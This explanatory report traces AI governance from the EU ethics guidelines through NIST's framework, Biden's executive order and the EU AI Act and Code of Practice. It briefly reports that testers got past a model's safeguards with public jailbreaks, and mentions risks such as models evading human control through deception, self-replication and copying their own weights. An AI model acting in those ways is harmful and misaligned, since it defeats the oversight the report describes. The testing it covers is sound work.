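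In a communication published with the guidelines, the Commission conceded that they were not binding, but pointed out that existing EU laws on safety, privacy and the environment already contained parts of the seven requirements. A company that ignored the guidelines on personal data, for example, could still face a large fine under the GDPR. This argument is much weaker for technical robustness, because no general law then required a developer to test an AI system that was not part of a regulated product.

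The other reply was that voluntary guidelines could prepare the way for law. Metzinger himself thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, and he wanted Europe to build on them. In June 2019 the same expert group recommended rules in proportion to risk and a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The following month Ursula von der Leyen, about to become president of the Commission, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. The Commission published a discussion paper instead. Metzinger was right that the guidelines had no force of their own, but they did lead towards binding rules, so it is hard to dismiss them as only a way to avoid regulation.

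### Germany's five levels of risk

A law that treats AI according to risk needs a way to decide which systems are risky. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which the government set up in July 2018, proposed one on 23 October 2019. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Germany's data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind*, its 16 members made 75 recommendations in a 240-page report. The recommendations covered all algorithmic systems, not only AI, and so included simple formulas, which can also deny someone a loan.

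The Data Ethics Commission (2019) sorted systems into five levels according to how likely they were to cause harm and how severe it would be:

| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or very little | No special rules |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment and later checks |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Also, approval before use where appropriate |
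| 4 | Serious | Also, a live connection through which a regulator can watch the system |
| 5 | Unacceptable | A complete or partial ban |

Most systems would be at the bottom of the scheme and need no regulation at all, according to slides from IRDT (2021), a digital law institute in Trier. The slides also distinguish three ways an algorithm can affect a decision. A person may use its output as one piece of information, the output may leave that person little real choice, or the system may decide alone. The distinction is helpful because a person can sign off on a decision without having made it.

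The scheme's weak point is the effort of judging the likelihood and severity of harm for each system and then defending the difference between, say, "significant" and "serious". The German commission recommended a set of criteria for this, but companies would have an incentive to argue for a lower level. vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organizations, nevertheless wanted the EU to act on the recommendations, and set out its demands in *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019).

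### The two-part test of the White Paper

The European Commission followed von der Leyen's promise with a discussion paper, the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 19 February 2020. It divided AI into high risk and everything else. To count as high risk, an application had to meet two conditions. First, it had to be in a listed sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare. Second, its use in that sector had to be likely to create significant risks, such as injuring someone or affecting their legal rights. A program that booked hospital appointments would normally meet only the first condition.

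The Commission allowed exceptions for AI used in recruitment and AI that identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features. It would treat both as high risk in any sector.

High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, among others. They would also have to be assessed against these requirements before going on the market, which Inside Privacy's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* called a core element of the plan. Makers of other systems could follow the requirements voluntarily and earn a quality label. The proposal for mandatory assessment before sale went much further towards control than the ethics guidelines had.

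### A hiring program under both schemes

Suppose a chain of shops receives 1,000 job applications and buys a program to rank them. A recruiter reads the top 50, and nobody reads the rest. The program's makers trained it on the chain's past hiring decisions, which favoured men, so it gives women lower scores.

Under the German scheme, an assessor would first consider the possible harm. Losing a chance at a job is serious, and discrimination could affect hundreds of applicants at once. The assessor would also consider who makes the decision. A recruiter chooses among the top 50 applicants, but the program in effect rejects the other 950 on its own. Level 3 seems reasonable, which could mean that the program needs approval before the chain uses it. If one supplier sold the same program to most large employers in Germany, a woman it scored badly could be shut out of much of the job market. The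 assessor might then choose level 4 and give a regulator a live view of the rankings.

Under the White Paper, the mandatory rules would cover the program only because of an exception for recruitment. Retail is not an obvious candidate for a list of high-risk sectors, so without the exception the program would not meet the first part of the test and would escape the rules, however unfair its rankings. The maker would have to show that the training data were suitable and that people could oversee the program, and pass an assessment before selling it. Comparing the scores of men and women with similar qualifications would probably reveal the fault.

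The exception is too broad in some cases. If the chain also bought AI software that only found convenient times for interviews, the German scheme would probably put it at level 1, but the White Paper, read literally, would treat it as high risk because the chain used it for recruitment. The White Paper could also miss harmful uses. A shop's program that charged some customers more based on their personal data could do regular harm and still face no mandatory AI rules, because retail was not on the list and pricing was not an exception.

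Critics of the White Paper raised two objections to its test. The Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, supported limiting strict rules to high-risk uses, but argued in its own *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* that companies could not tell when a risk was "significant". The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2020), wanted a more finely graded scheme that would match every significant harm with a suitable safeguard. The German levels would have met the supervisor's objection better than the think tank's, since they replaced one disputed boundary with four. In the draft AI Act of April 2021, the Commission replaced the two-part test with a list of specific uses, which included screening job applicants.

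## Risk management and reporting duties in the United States, 2022 to 2024

While the EU was turning its list of high-risk uses into law, the United States introduced controls through separate measures. Between 2022 and 2024, the federal government published a method for managing AI risks, obtained promises from the largest developers, and then ordered developers to report on their most powerful models. Its strictest rules applied to its own agencies. Congress passed no general AI law in these years, so most of these measures depended on voluntary cooperation or presidential orders.

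The White House science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. Its five principles were that automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, should protect people's data, should come with notice and an explanation, and should let people turn to a human instead. Despite its name, the document created no legal rights, so someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm could not sue under it.

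### The NIST framework in a hospital

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, just over two years after Congress ordered it. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair. It groups the work of achieving this into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides these into 72 more specific outcomes.

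Under "govern", the hospital makes an executive responsible for the decision to use the program and trains the staff who will work with it. The hospital also adds the program to an inventory of its AI systems, plans how to retire it safely, and writes down what nurses should do if the supplier's servers fail.

"Map" means understanding the program in its setting. The hospital records what the program is for, who will use it, what it cannot do and whom it could hurt. It might note, for example, that the supplier trained the program only on adults, although a fifth of the hospital's emergency patients are children. The hospital estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, then makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

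"Measure" covers testing the program in conditions close to real ones, both before it goes into use and regularly afterwards. Suppose the hospital runs the program on the records of 60 men and 40 women, all past patients who turned out to be having heart attacks. It rates 57 of the men and 32 of the women as urgent. The overall score of 89% might equal the nurses' record, but the program has missed one woman in five and only one man in twenty. NIST wants people who did not build the system to take part in such assessments, and wants organizations to document any risk they cannot measure.

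Under "manage", the hospital decides what to do about the result. It could reject the program, have a nurse check every woman with chest pain, pass part of the risk to the supplier in the contract, or accept the risk. It also needs a way to switch the program off and a procedure for reporting errors to the people they affect. The hospital repeats the mapping and measuring as conditions change.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework prompts organizations to look for faults that an average score would hide. It is much less useful for deciding how many faults are acceptable, because each organization sets its own tolerance for risk. One hospital could accept missing at most one heart attack in fifty, another could accept one in ten, and both would have followed the framework. Users may also choose only the outcomes that suit them. NIST is now revising the framework.

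### What the 2024 profile added

The framework came out two months after ChatGPT and did not specifically address systems that write text or make images. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion profile for generative AI, listed twelve risks that such systems create or make worse. They include easier access to information about weapons, help with cyberattacks, leaks of personal data, abusive imagery, and "confabulation", NIST's word for confident but false output. In a hospital, confabulation could put an invented line in a patient's summary and lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

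The profile is far more practical than the twelve headings suggest. It contains more than 200 suggested actions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). These focus on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and ways to show where content came from.

NIST limited the profile to risks for which it had evidence in mid-2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. It cited studies in which language models gave little more help with biological weapons than a search engine did, a finding that applied only to the models of the time. The profile's twelve risks do not include a system evading human control, a subject the 2016 research plan had raised under value alignment. Requiring evidence keeps guidance credible, but companies then get advice on a new danger only after somebody has demonstrated it.

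### From promises to a reporting duty

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test their systems inside and outside the company before release, protect their models against theft, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were specific enough for an outsider to notice a flagrant breach, but no company had to show its tests to the government.

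President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of the order gave tasks to federal agencies, including writing the generative AI profile, but Section 4.2 applied to companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intention to do so.

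The order defined such a model as one with broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
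- finding and exploiting software weaknesses across a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception

A model counted even if its maker had added safeguards, which was sensible because users can often get round them.

Companies had to report any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack. They had to state who owned and held the model's weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to copy it, and how they protected those weights. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers to find dangerous or unexpected behaviour, and describe what they had done to make the model safer. Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, the reports had to cover any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

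The duty was only to report. A company could tell Commerce that its model had helped testers design a pathogen, then release the model the next day without breaching the order. The government would at least have known about the result, and could have warned the company or used other powers.

Two other parts of section 4 put indirect pressure on companies. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require the laboratories they fund to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The DNA requirement was a well-chosen control because it would work against a dangerous order regardless of which AI model, if any, had helped design it.

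### Was the Defense Production Act a sound basis?

Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make private companies report. This Korean War law is best known for letting the government require manufacturers to fill its orders first, but it also allows the president to collect information from industry. Wilful refusal can bring up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, a small sum for companies of this size.

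Republicans in Congress objected that the act was meant for military supply and emergencies, and that Biden was using it to regulate a civilian technology without Congress's consent. In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". Defenders of the order replied that Commerce had long used the same power to survey industries important to defence, and that models capable of helping with cyberattacks or weapons were plainly important to defence too.

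The order's defenders had the better argument on the duty to report. Their case would have been much weaker if the order had claimed a power to block releases. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order's more serious weakness was political. The objectors were right that Congress had never voted for these duties, so it had no stake in keeping them.

### Counting the computation

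Commerce could not know a model's capabilities before its developer finished training it. The order therefore used the amount of computation as a test until Commerce set its own technical conditions.

| What a company had | Level above which it had to report |
|---|---|
| A general model | 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 operations in training |
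| A computing cluster in one data centre, with fast links | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. The order also counted whole-number operations, so a developer could not avoid it by changing the number format. The first two thresholds are total numbers of operations, and the third is a number of operations per second. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or just under 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

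For most language models a simple formula gives a good estimate of the total:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word. To make its prediction for each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count.

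Meta's Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters in its largest version and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's model was one of the largest of its day. Its training used well over the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but only 38% of the 10^26 that required a report in the United States. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold. By public estimates, no model released while the order was in force reached it. The general threshold was therefore aimed at the next generation of models, whose developers had to report their plans.

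Many researchers doubted that computation was a good measure of danger. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in July 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Better data and methods let developers get the same ability from less training computation, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. A model can also gain ability after training, for example through access to software tools or more computation when it answers. A very large weather forecasting model could exceed the threshold without endangering anyone.

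Governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the compute thresholds that year as a first filter. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and the figure is hard to fake by much and roughly tracks both cost and general ability. Regulators can then use tests to decide which models above the threshold are dangerous. This defence works for a reporting duty, where a false alarm results in some paperwork. However, the thresholds miss dangerous models that fall below them, and Commerce would have had to keep updating them, as the order required.

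The other common complaint was about the burden on developers. Within days of the order, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others wrote to Biden that the order's definition of a dual-use model could cover small companies and open-source developers. For general models, the threshold largely prevents this. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes around 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, and a company that can spend that much can also afford to file reports. When Commerce proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports in September 2024, it expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

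The complaint is stronger for biology. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10^23 operations, the biological threshold, costs about $140,000, which a university laboratory or a small start-up could afford. ESM3, a protein model released in June 2024, used about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. A lower threshold for biology made sense because a specialized model needs less computation to be useful, but it shifted the burden to people who were less likely to have lawyers.

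### Stricter rules for federal agencies

The federal government set its firmest requirements for its own systems. On 28 March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10, which set rules for how agencies use AI. It gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to either apply minimum practices to any AI that significantly affected people's safety or rights, or stop using it. The memorandum did not apply to AI in national security systems, and it exempted the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices.

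If the hospital with the triage program belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, much of what NIST recommended would now be compulsory. The budget office presumed that AI for "flagging patients for interventions" affected safety. The department would have to:

- assess the program's purpose, risks and data, and drop it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks
- test it in realistic conditions
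- have someone who had not helped to develop it review the results
- monitor it, and repeat the tests at least once a year
- train staff, including against the habit of trusting a machine too readily
- require human oversight for decisions with serious consequences, or a fail-safe where nobody could step in quickly enough
- tell the public in plain language what it did

The extra rules on rights would probably apply too, because the program affects access to healthcare. The department would have to compare the program's accuracy across groups, correct harmful disparities, tell patients about decisions against them and, where practicable, offer a human alternative. A program that missed one woman in five would probably break these rules, whereas the NIST framework would have allowed the hospital to document the risk and accept it.

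An agency could keep using a system that did not comply if it had an extension or a waiver. The budget office could grant one extension of up to a year if the agency explained the delay and had a plan to comply. The agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular system on the ground that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary.

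The waiver was the main weakness because the same officer was responsible for both promoting AI in the agency and managing its risks. An officer under pressure to launch a service would be judging whether the safeguards were worth the delay. Publication partly addressed this, since journalists and members of Congress could question a poor justification.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published a draft of its memorandum in November 2023 and took public comments for about a month, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The final memorandum cited two statutes, including the AI in Government Act of 2020, as well as Biden's order, which gave it a stronger legal basis than the reporting duty. After the change of president, minimum practices remained in revised form for what OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through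 Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* calls "high-impact AI".

### The US testing centre and the 2024 memorandum

Company reports are of limited use to a government that cannot check them. In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, a centre within NIST that would develop tests and guidance for advanced AI. The executive order had not named the institute, and no statute established it. In March 2024 Congress allowed it up to $10 million, less than a tenth of the cost of one training run at the reporting threshold.

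The U.S. AI Safety Institute had no power to require companies to provide their models, so it negotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it announced on 29 August 2024. The institute would receive major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would also work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the agreements were not legally binding.

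The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden issued on 24 October, clarified the centre's role by making it the government's main point of contact for developers on voluntary testing. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, the centre was to seek early tests of at least two frontier models before their release. These tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and malicious behaviour that a model carries out on its own. The centre was also to report to the president at least once a year, including on whether its methods were good enough.

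Some tests need secret information, since judging a model's advice on nuclear weapons requires knowing which parts are correct. The memorandum therefore directed the Department of Energy to develop nuclear and radiological tests within 120 days, and the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' ability to help with cyberattacks in the same period. The division of work was sensible, but it still depended on companies to supply their models.

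The memorandum also shows how closely the Biden administration tied AI safety to development. Its first objective was for the United States to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It called for faster visa processing for AI experts and faster permits for data centres and the power plants to run them, and warned that the country could lose ground to rivals if it did not act.

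A framework published the same day, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), covered how security agencies use AI. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* describes its separate categories for prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affect federal personnel. The prohibitions included systems that would violate constitutionally protected civil rights or automate the deployment of nuclear weapons, according to PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise*. The nuclear prohibition was a firmer version of the commitment to human control of nuclear weapons that the commission led by Eric Schmidt had asked for in 2021.

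### The first joint tests

The US centre and the UK institute published test results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic, on 19 November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that the Sonnet results were the first the two bodies had shared from parallel testing of a model before release. Staff asked the models questions, set them tasks that used software tools, and had experts watch them work. They compared each new model with older ones and gave the developer their findings before release. The findings were made public four weeks after Sonnet's release and about two weeks after o1's.

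The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
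| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The clearest change was in cybersecurity, where o1 solved 18 of the 40 public challenges, including three on cryptography that no other model had solved. Otherwise, it mostly matched or trailed the older models. The testers had to work around faults in how their version of o1 used tools, and warned that a better-adapted version might score higher.

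The four comparison models in December were the same four that the testers had examined in November, but the best score on the apprentice-level tasks rose from 36% to 46%, and the best on improving a machine-learning model fell from 57% to 49%. The tests or the way the staff ran them must have changed, and the effect on scores was larger than most of the gaps between a new model and its rivals. The two bodies called their findings preliminary and noted that they had worked with limited time and resources.

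The biology tests supported one objection to compute thresholds. On its own, Sonnet did about as well as the older models on multiple-choice research questions and usually much worse than human experts. When the US centre gave it specialist biology software, it did better and sometimes beat the experts. Its training computation was the same in both cases, so a compute threshold could not have captured the improvement that the tests measured.

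The most worrying result was that most of the publicly available "jailbreaks" US testers tried got past Sonnet's safeguards. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. British testers also routinely got past the safeguards, using public methods and some of their own. The testers noted that earlier models had the same weakness and that a developer may have other protections against misuse. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October, and under a voluntary agreement it was free to decide what to do about them.

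## How the EU AI Act turned a strategy into binding risk rules

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission published a revised Coordinated Plan on AI and a proposal for the AI Act. The plan again asked member states to invest in AI and carry out their national strategies, but they could still ignore it. The Act would bind companies and public bodies across the EU. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most governments that responded to AI risks in those years produced ethics guidelines and recommendations instead.

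The Commission took its method from EU product law, which already required makers of toys, lifts and medical devices to assess a product's safety before selling it. An AI system's intended purpose would determine how strict its rules were. A program that ranked job applicants would face many duties, while a spam filter would face none. This method worked well as long as makers could state a purpose for every system.

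### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the member states agreed their position in the Council on the Commission's proposal. The model behind it could write a poem, mark an exam or advise on a benefits claim, so it had no single intended purpose, and the proposal contained no duties for its developer. The Council's position largely left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk rules should apply to general-purpose systems. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament went further and called for developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products, to test them and reduce foreseeable risks whatever their eventual use.

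In a joint paper of 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and called for codes of conduct instead, with penalties only after repeated breaches. Developers would publish technical information, the results of bias studies and the intended uses of each model, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The three governments called this arrangement "mandatory self-regulation", a phrase Euractiv quoted in the title of *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). They argued that the risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself" and opposed what they called "un-tested norms", TechInformed reported. Critics thought the position also reflected the influence of Europe's model developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

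The three governments were right that a model's effects often depend on its use. A false sentence does more damage in a medical record than in a short story. But a small company that builds medical software on somebody else's model usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, so a rule that applies only to the software makes the company responsible for faults it cannot fix. Some dangers also do not depend on the application. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so through any product that gives open access to it.

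The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament got binding duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most capable. The three governments got a code that companies could use to show compliance, and a one-year gap between the start of model developers' duties and the first possible fines. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024, the Council followed on 21 May, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

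### Four classes of use

| Class | Examples | Main effect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; reading emotions at work or school | Nobody may sell or use the system | February 2025 |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants; scoring borrowers; safety parts of medical devices | Duties before and after sale | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products |
| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must be able to know that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
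| Everything else | Spam filters; most video games | No special duties | Not applicable |

The high-risk dates are later than in the original law because the EU postponed them in 2026. The risk classes can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also tell them that it is a machine.

The prohibitions include some of the "red lines" that Thomas Metzinger wanted in the 2019 ethics guidelines. The Act bans scoring citizens when this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment. It also bans systems that manipulate people in harmful ways and programs that predict whether a person will commit a crime from their profile alone. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as looking for a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. The 2026 amendment added a ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material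 or sexual images of real people without their consent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act leaves out two of Metzinger's red lines: autonomous weapons, because it does not cover military AI, and AI that people can no longer understand and control.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

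- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit and emergency care
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and elections

A listed system does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but its maker has to document why. This exception solves a problem with the 2020 White Paper, under which software that found times for job interviews would have been high-risk. The exception never covers systems that profile people, so the program in the earlier example, which ranked 1,000 job applicants for a chain of shops, is still high-risk.

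### Managing the risks of the hiring program

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the maker of a high-risk system to run a four-step risk management system for as long as the product is in use.

First, the maker identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks the program poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use it as intended. For the hiring program, the obvious risk is that it has learned to favour men from past decisions that did so.

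Second, it estimates how serious the risks are in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. For example, an employer might choose whom to dismiss using scores that the maker designed for recruitment.

Third, it looks for other risks in the data it collects after sale. Complaints might show that the program marks down people who took time off to care for a parent.

Fourth, it adopts measures against the risks, in a set order of preference. It should first remove or reduce a risk through design as far as technically feasible, perhaps by retraining the program on fairer data. It should then control any risk that remains, for instance with an alert when the shortlist has a far smaller share of women than the applicant pool. It also has to give employers the information they need and, where appropriate, train their staff.

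The maker must test the program before sale against measures and thresholds set beforehand. Suppose it writes 2,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and decides that the program must shortlist women at no less than 95% of the rate for men. If the program picks 100 of the men and 70 of the women, it fails, because the rate for women is only 70% of the rate for men. The maker cannot lower the threshold after seeing this result without leaving a record of the change. It must also consider whether the program is likely to harm people under 18, which matters for a chain that hires teenagers for Saturday jobs.

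After these steps, the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not set an acceptable level or specify who judges. The maker judges first, and another maker could have chosen 80% instead of 95%. The voluntary NIST framework has the same gap, but under the Act a regulator can demand the records and dispute the choice. European technical standards should eventually narrow the range of acceptable choices.

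Article 9 also covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It therefore arguably excludes the added harm to rejected applicants when most large employers use the same hiring program, because the maker can design the program to score applicants more fairly but can't reduce its market share that way.

### What the people in charge must be able to do

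Article 14 covers human oversight. The maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things they must be able to do. Applied to a recruiter who uses the hiring program, these are:

1. understand what the program can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
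3. interpret the scores correctly, for example by knowing that a gap of two points means nothing
4. ignore, override or reverse a ranking
5. stop the program safely, with a button or a similar procedure

The oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and setting. The Act is most specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate. That would remove the check from some of the uses where a mistaken match could do the most harm.

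The article deals mainly with people's abilities and much less with their actions. A recruiter could have all five abilities and still read only the top 50 applications, leaving the program to reject the other 950. Employers must assign oversight to trained and competent staff, but the Act does not require those staff to read every application. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, partly fills this gap by restricting important decisions made by a machine alone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking of applicants that nobody checks.

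### The route to market

With the high-risk rules in force, the maker of the hiring program would go through these steps:

1. **Classify.** The program filters and evaluates job applicants, which Annex III lists, and it profiles them, so no exception is available.
2. **Build and document.** Besides managing risks and allowing for oversight, the maker checks its training data for bias, makes the program keep logs, meets standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, and writes technical documentation and instructions.
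3. **Assess.** The maker checks its own work against the requirements. Only some biometric systems on the Annex III list need an independent assessor.
4. **Declare and register.** It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that also appears on toys and kettles, and enters the program in an EU database.
5. **Sell and monitor.** It follows how the program performs, reports serious incidents to the national authority, generally within 15 days, and repeats the assessment if it changes the program substantially.

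The chain of shops has duties too. It must follow the instructions, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the program. A public employer would also have to assess the program's effect on people's rights before first using it, but a private chain of shops would not.

Self-assessment is the weakest part of this route, because the maker has a financial interest in the result and no outsider has to see the test in which women did worse. But independent assessors are scarce, and requiring one for every listed system would be slow and expensive. The maker must also keep its documentation for ten years, so national authorities could later discover a false declaration, but only if they have the staff to ask for the documents. Victims of hiring discrimination also struggle to detect it, because rejected applicants seldom see how others scored.

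### Duties for general-purpose models

The developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. If the maker of the hiring program used OpenAI's model, it would need this information for its own risk assessment. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

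Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Joe Biden's executive order.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. The developer can then argue that the model's abilities do not pose a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such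 as the model's test results and its reach, including whether at least 10,000 business users in the EU have access to it.

The developer of a model with systemic risk has four extra duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
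- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack and theft

Biden's order required developers to report their tests and security measures. The Act requires them to reduce the risks as well.

### The Code of Practice

These four duties take up less than a page, so companies needed more detail. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, spent nine months drafting a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains ten commitments and names four risks that every signatory has to examine:

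- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of many people or of powerful decision-makers

The second does not appear in NIST's 2024 list of risks from generative AI. The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

Suppose a company is assessing the risk of biological weapons from a newly trained model. It must define measurable levels of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached. One level might be repeating textbook material, and the next might be guiding a biology graduate through the steps of making a known pathogen. The company tests the model, usually with independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then adds a safety margin, because the testers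 may not have drawn out everything the model can do.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company commits not to proceed. It has to hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The company must give a report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising AI, by release, although the Office can allow up to 15 more working days if it receives an interim version. In the report, the company must justify the decision and include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. The samples are useful because a reader can check whether a failed test shows a lack of ability or a badly worded question.

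Signatories also accept deadlines for a first report after they learn that their model was involved in an incident:

| Incident | Days to first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of storage | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 |

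The deadlines apply even if the company only suspects it is reasonably likely that its model caused the incident. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

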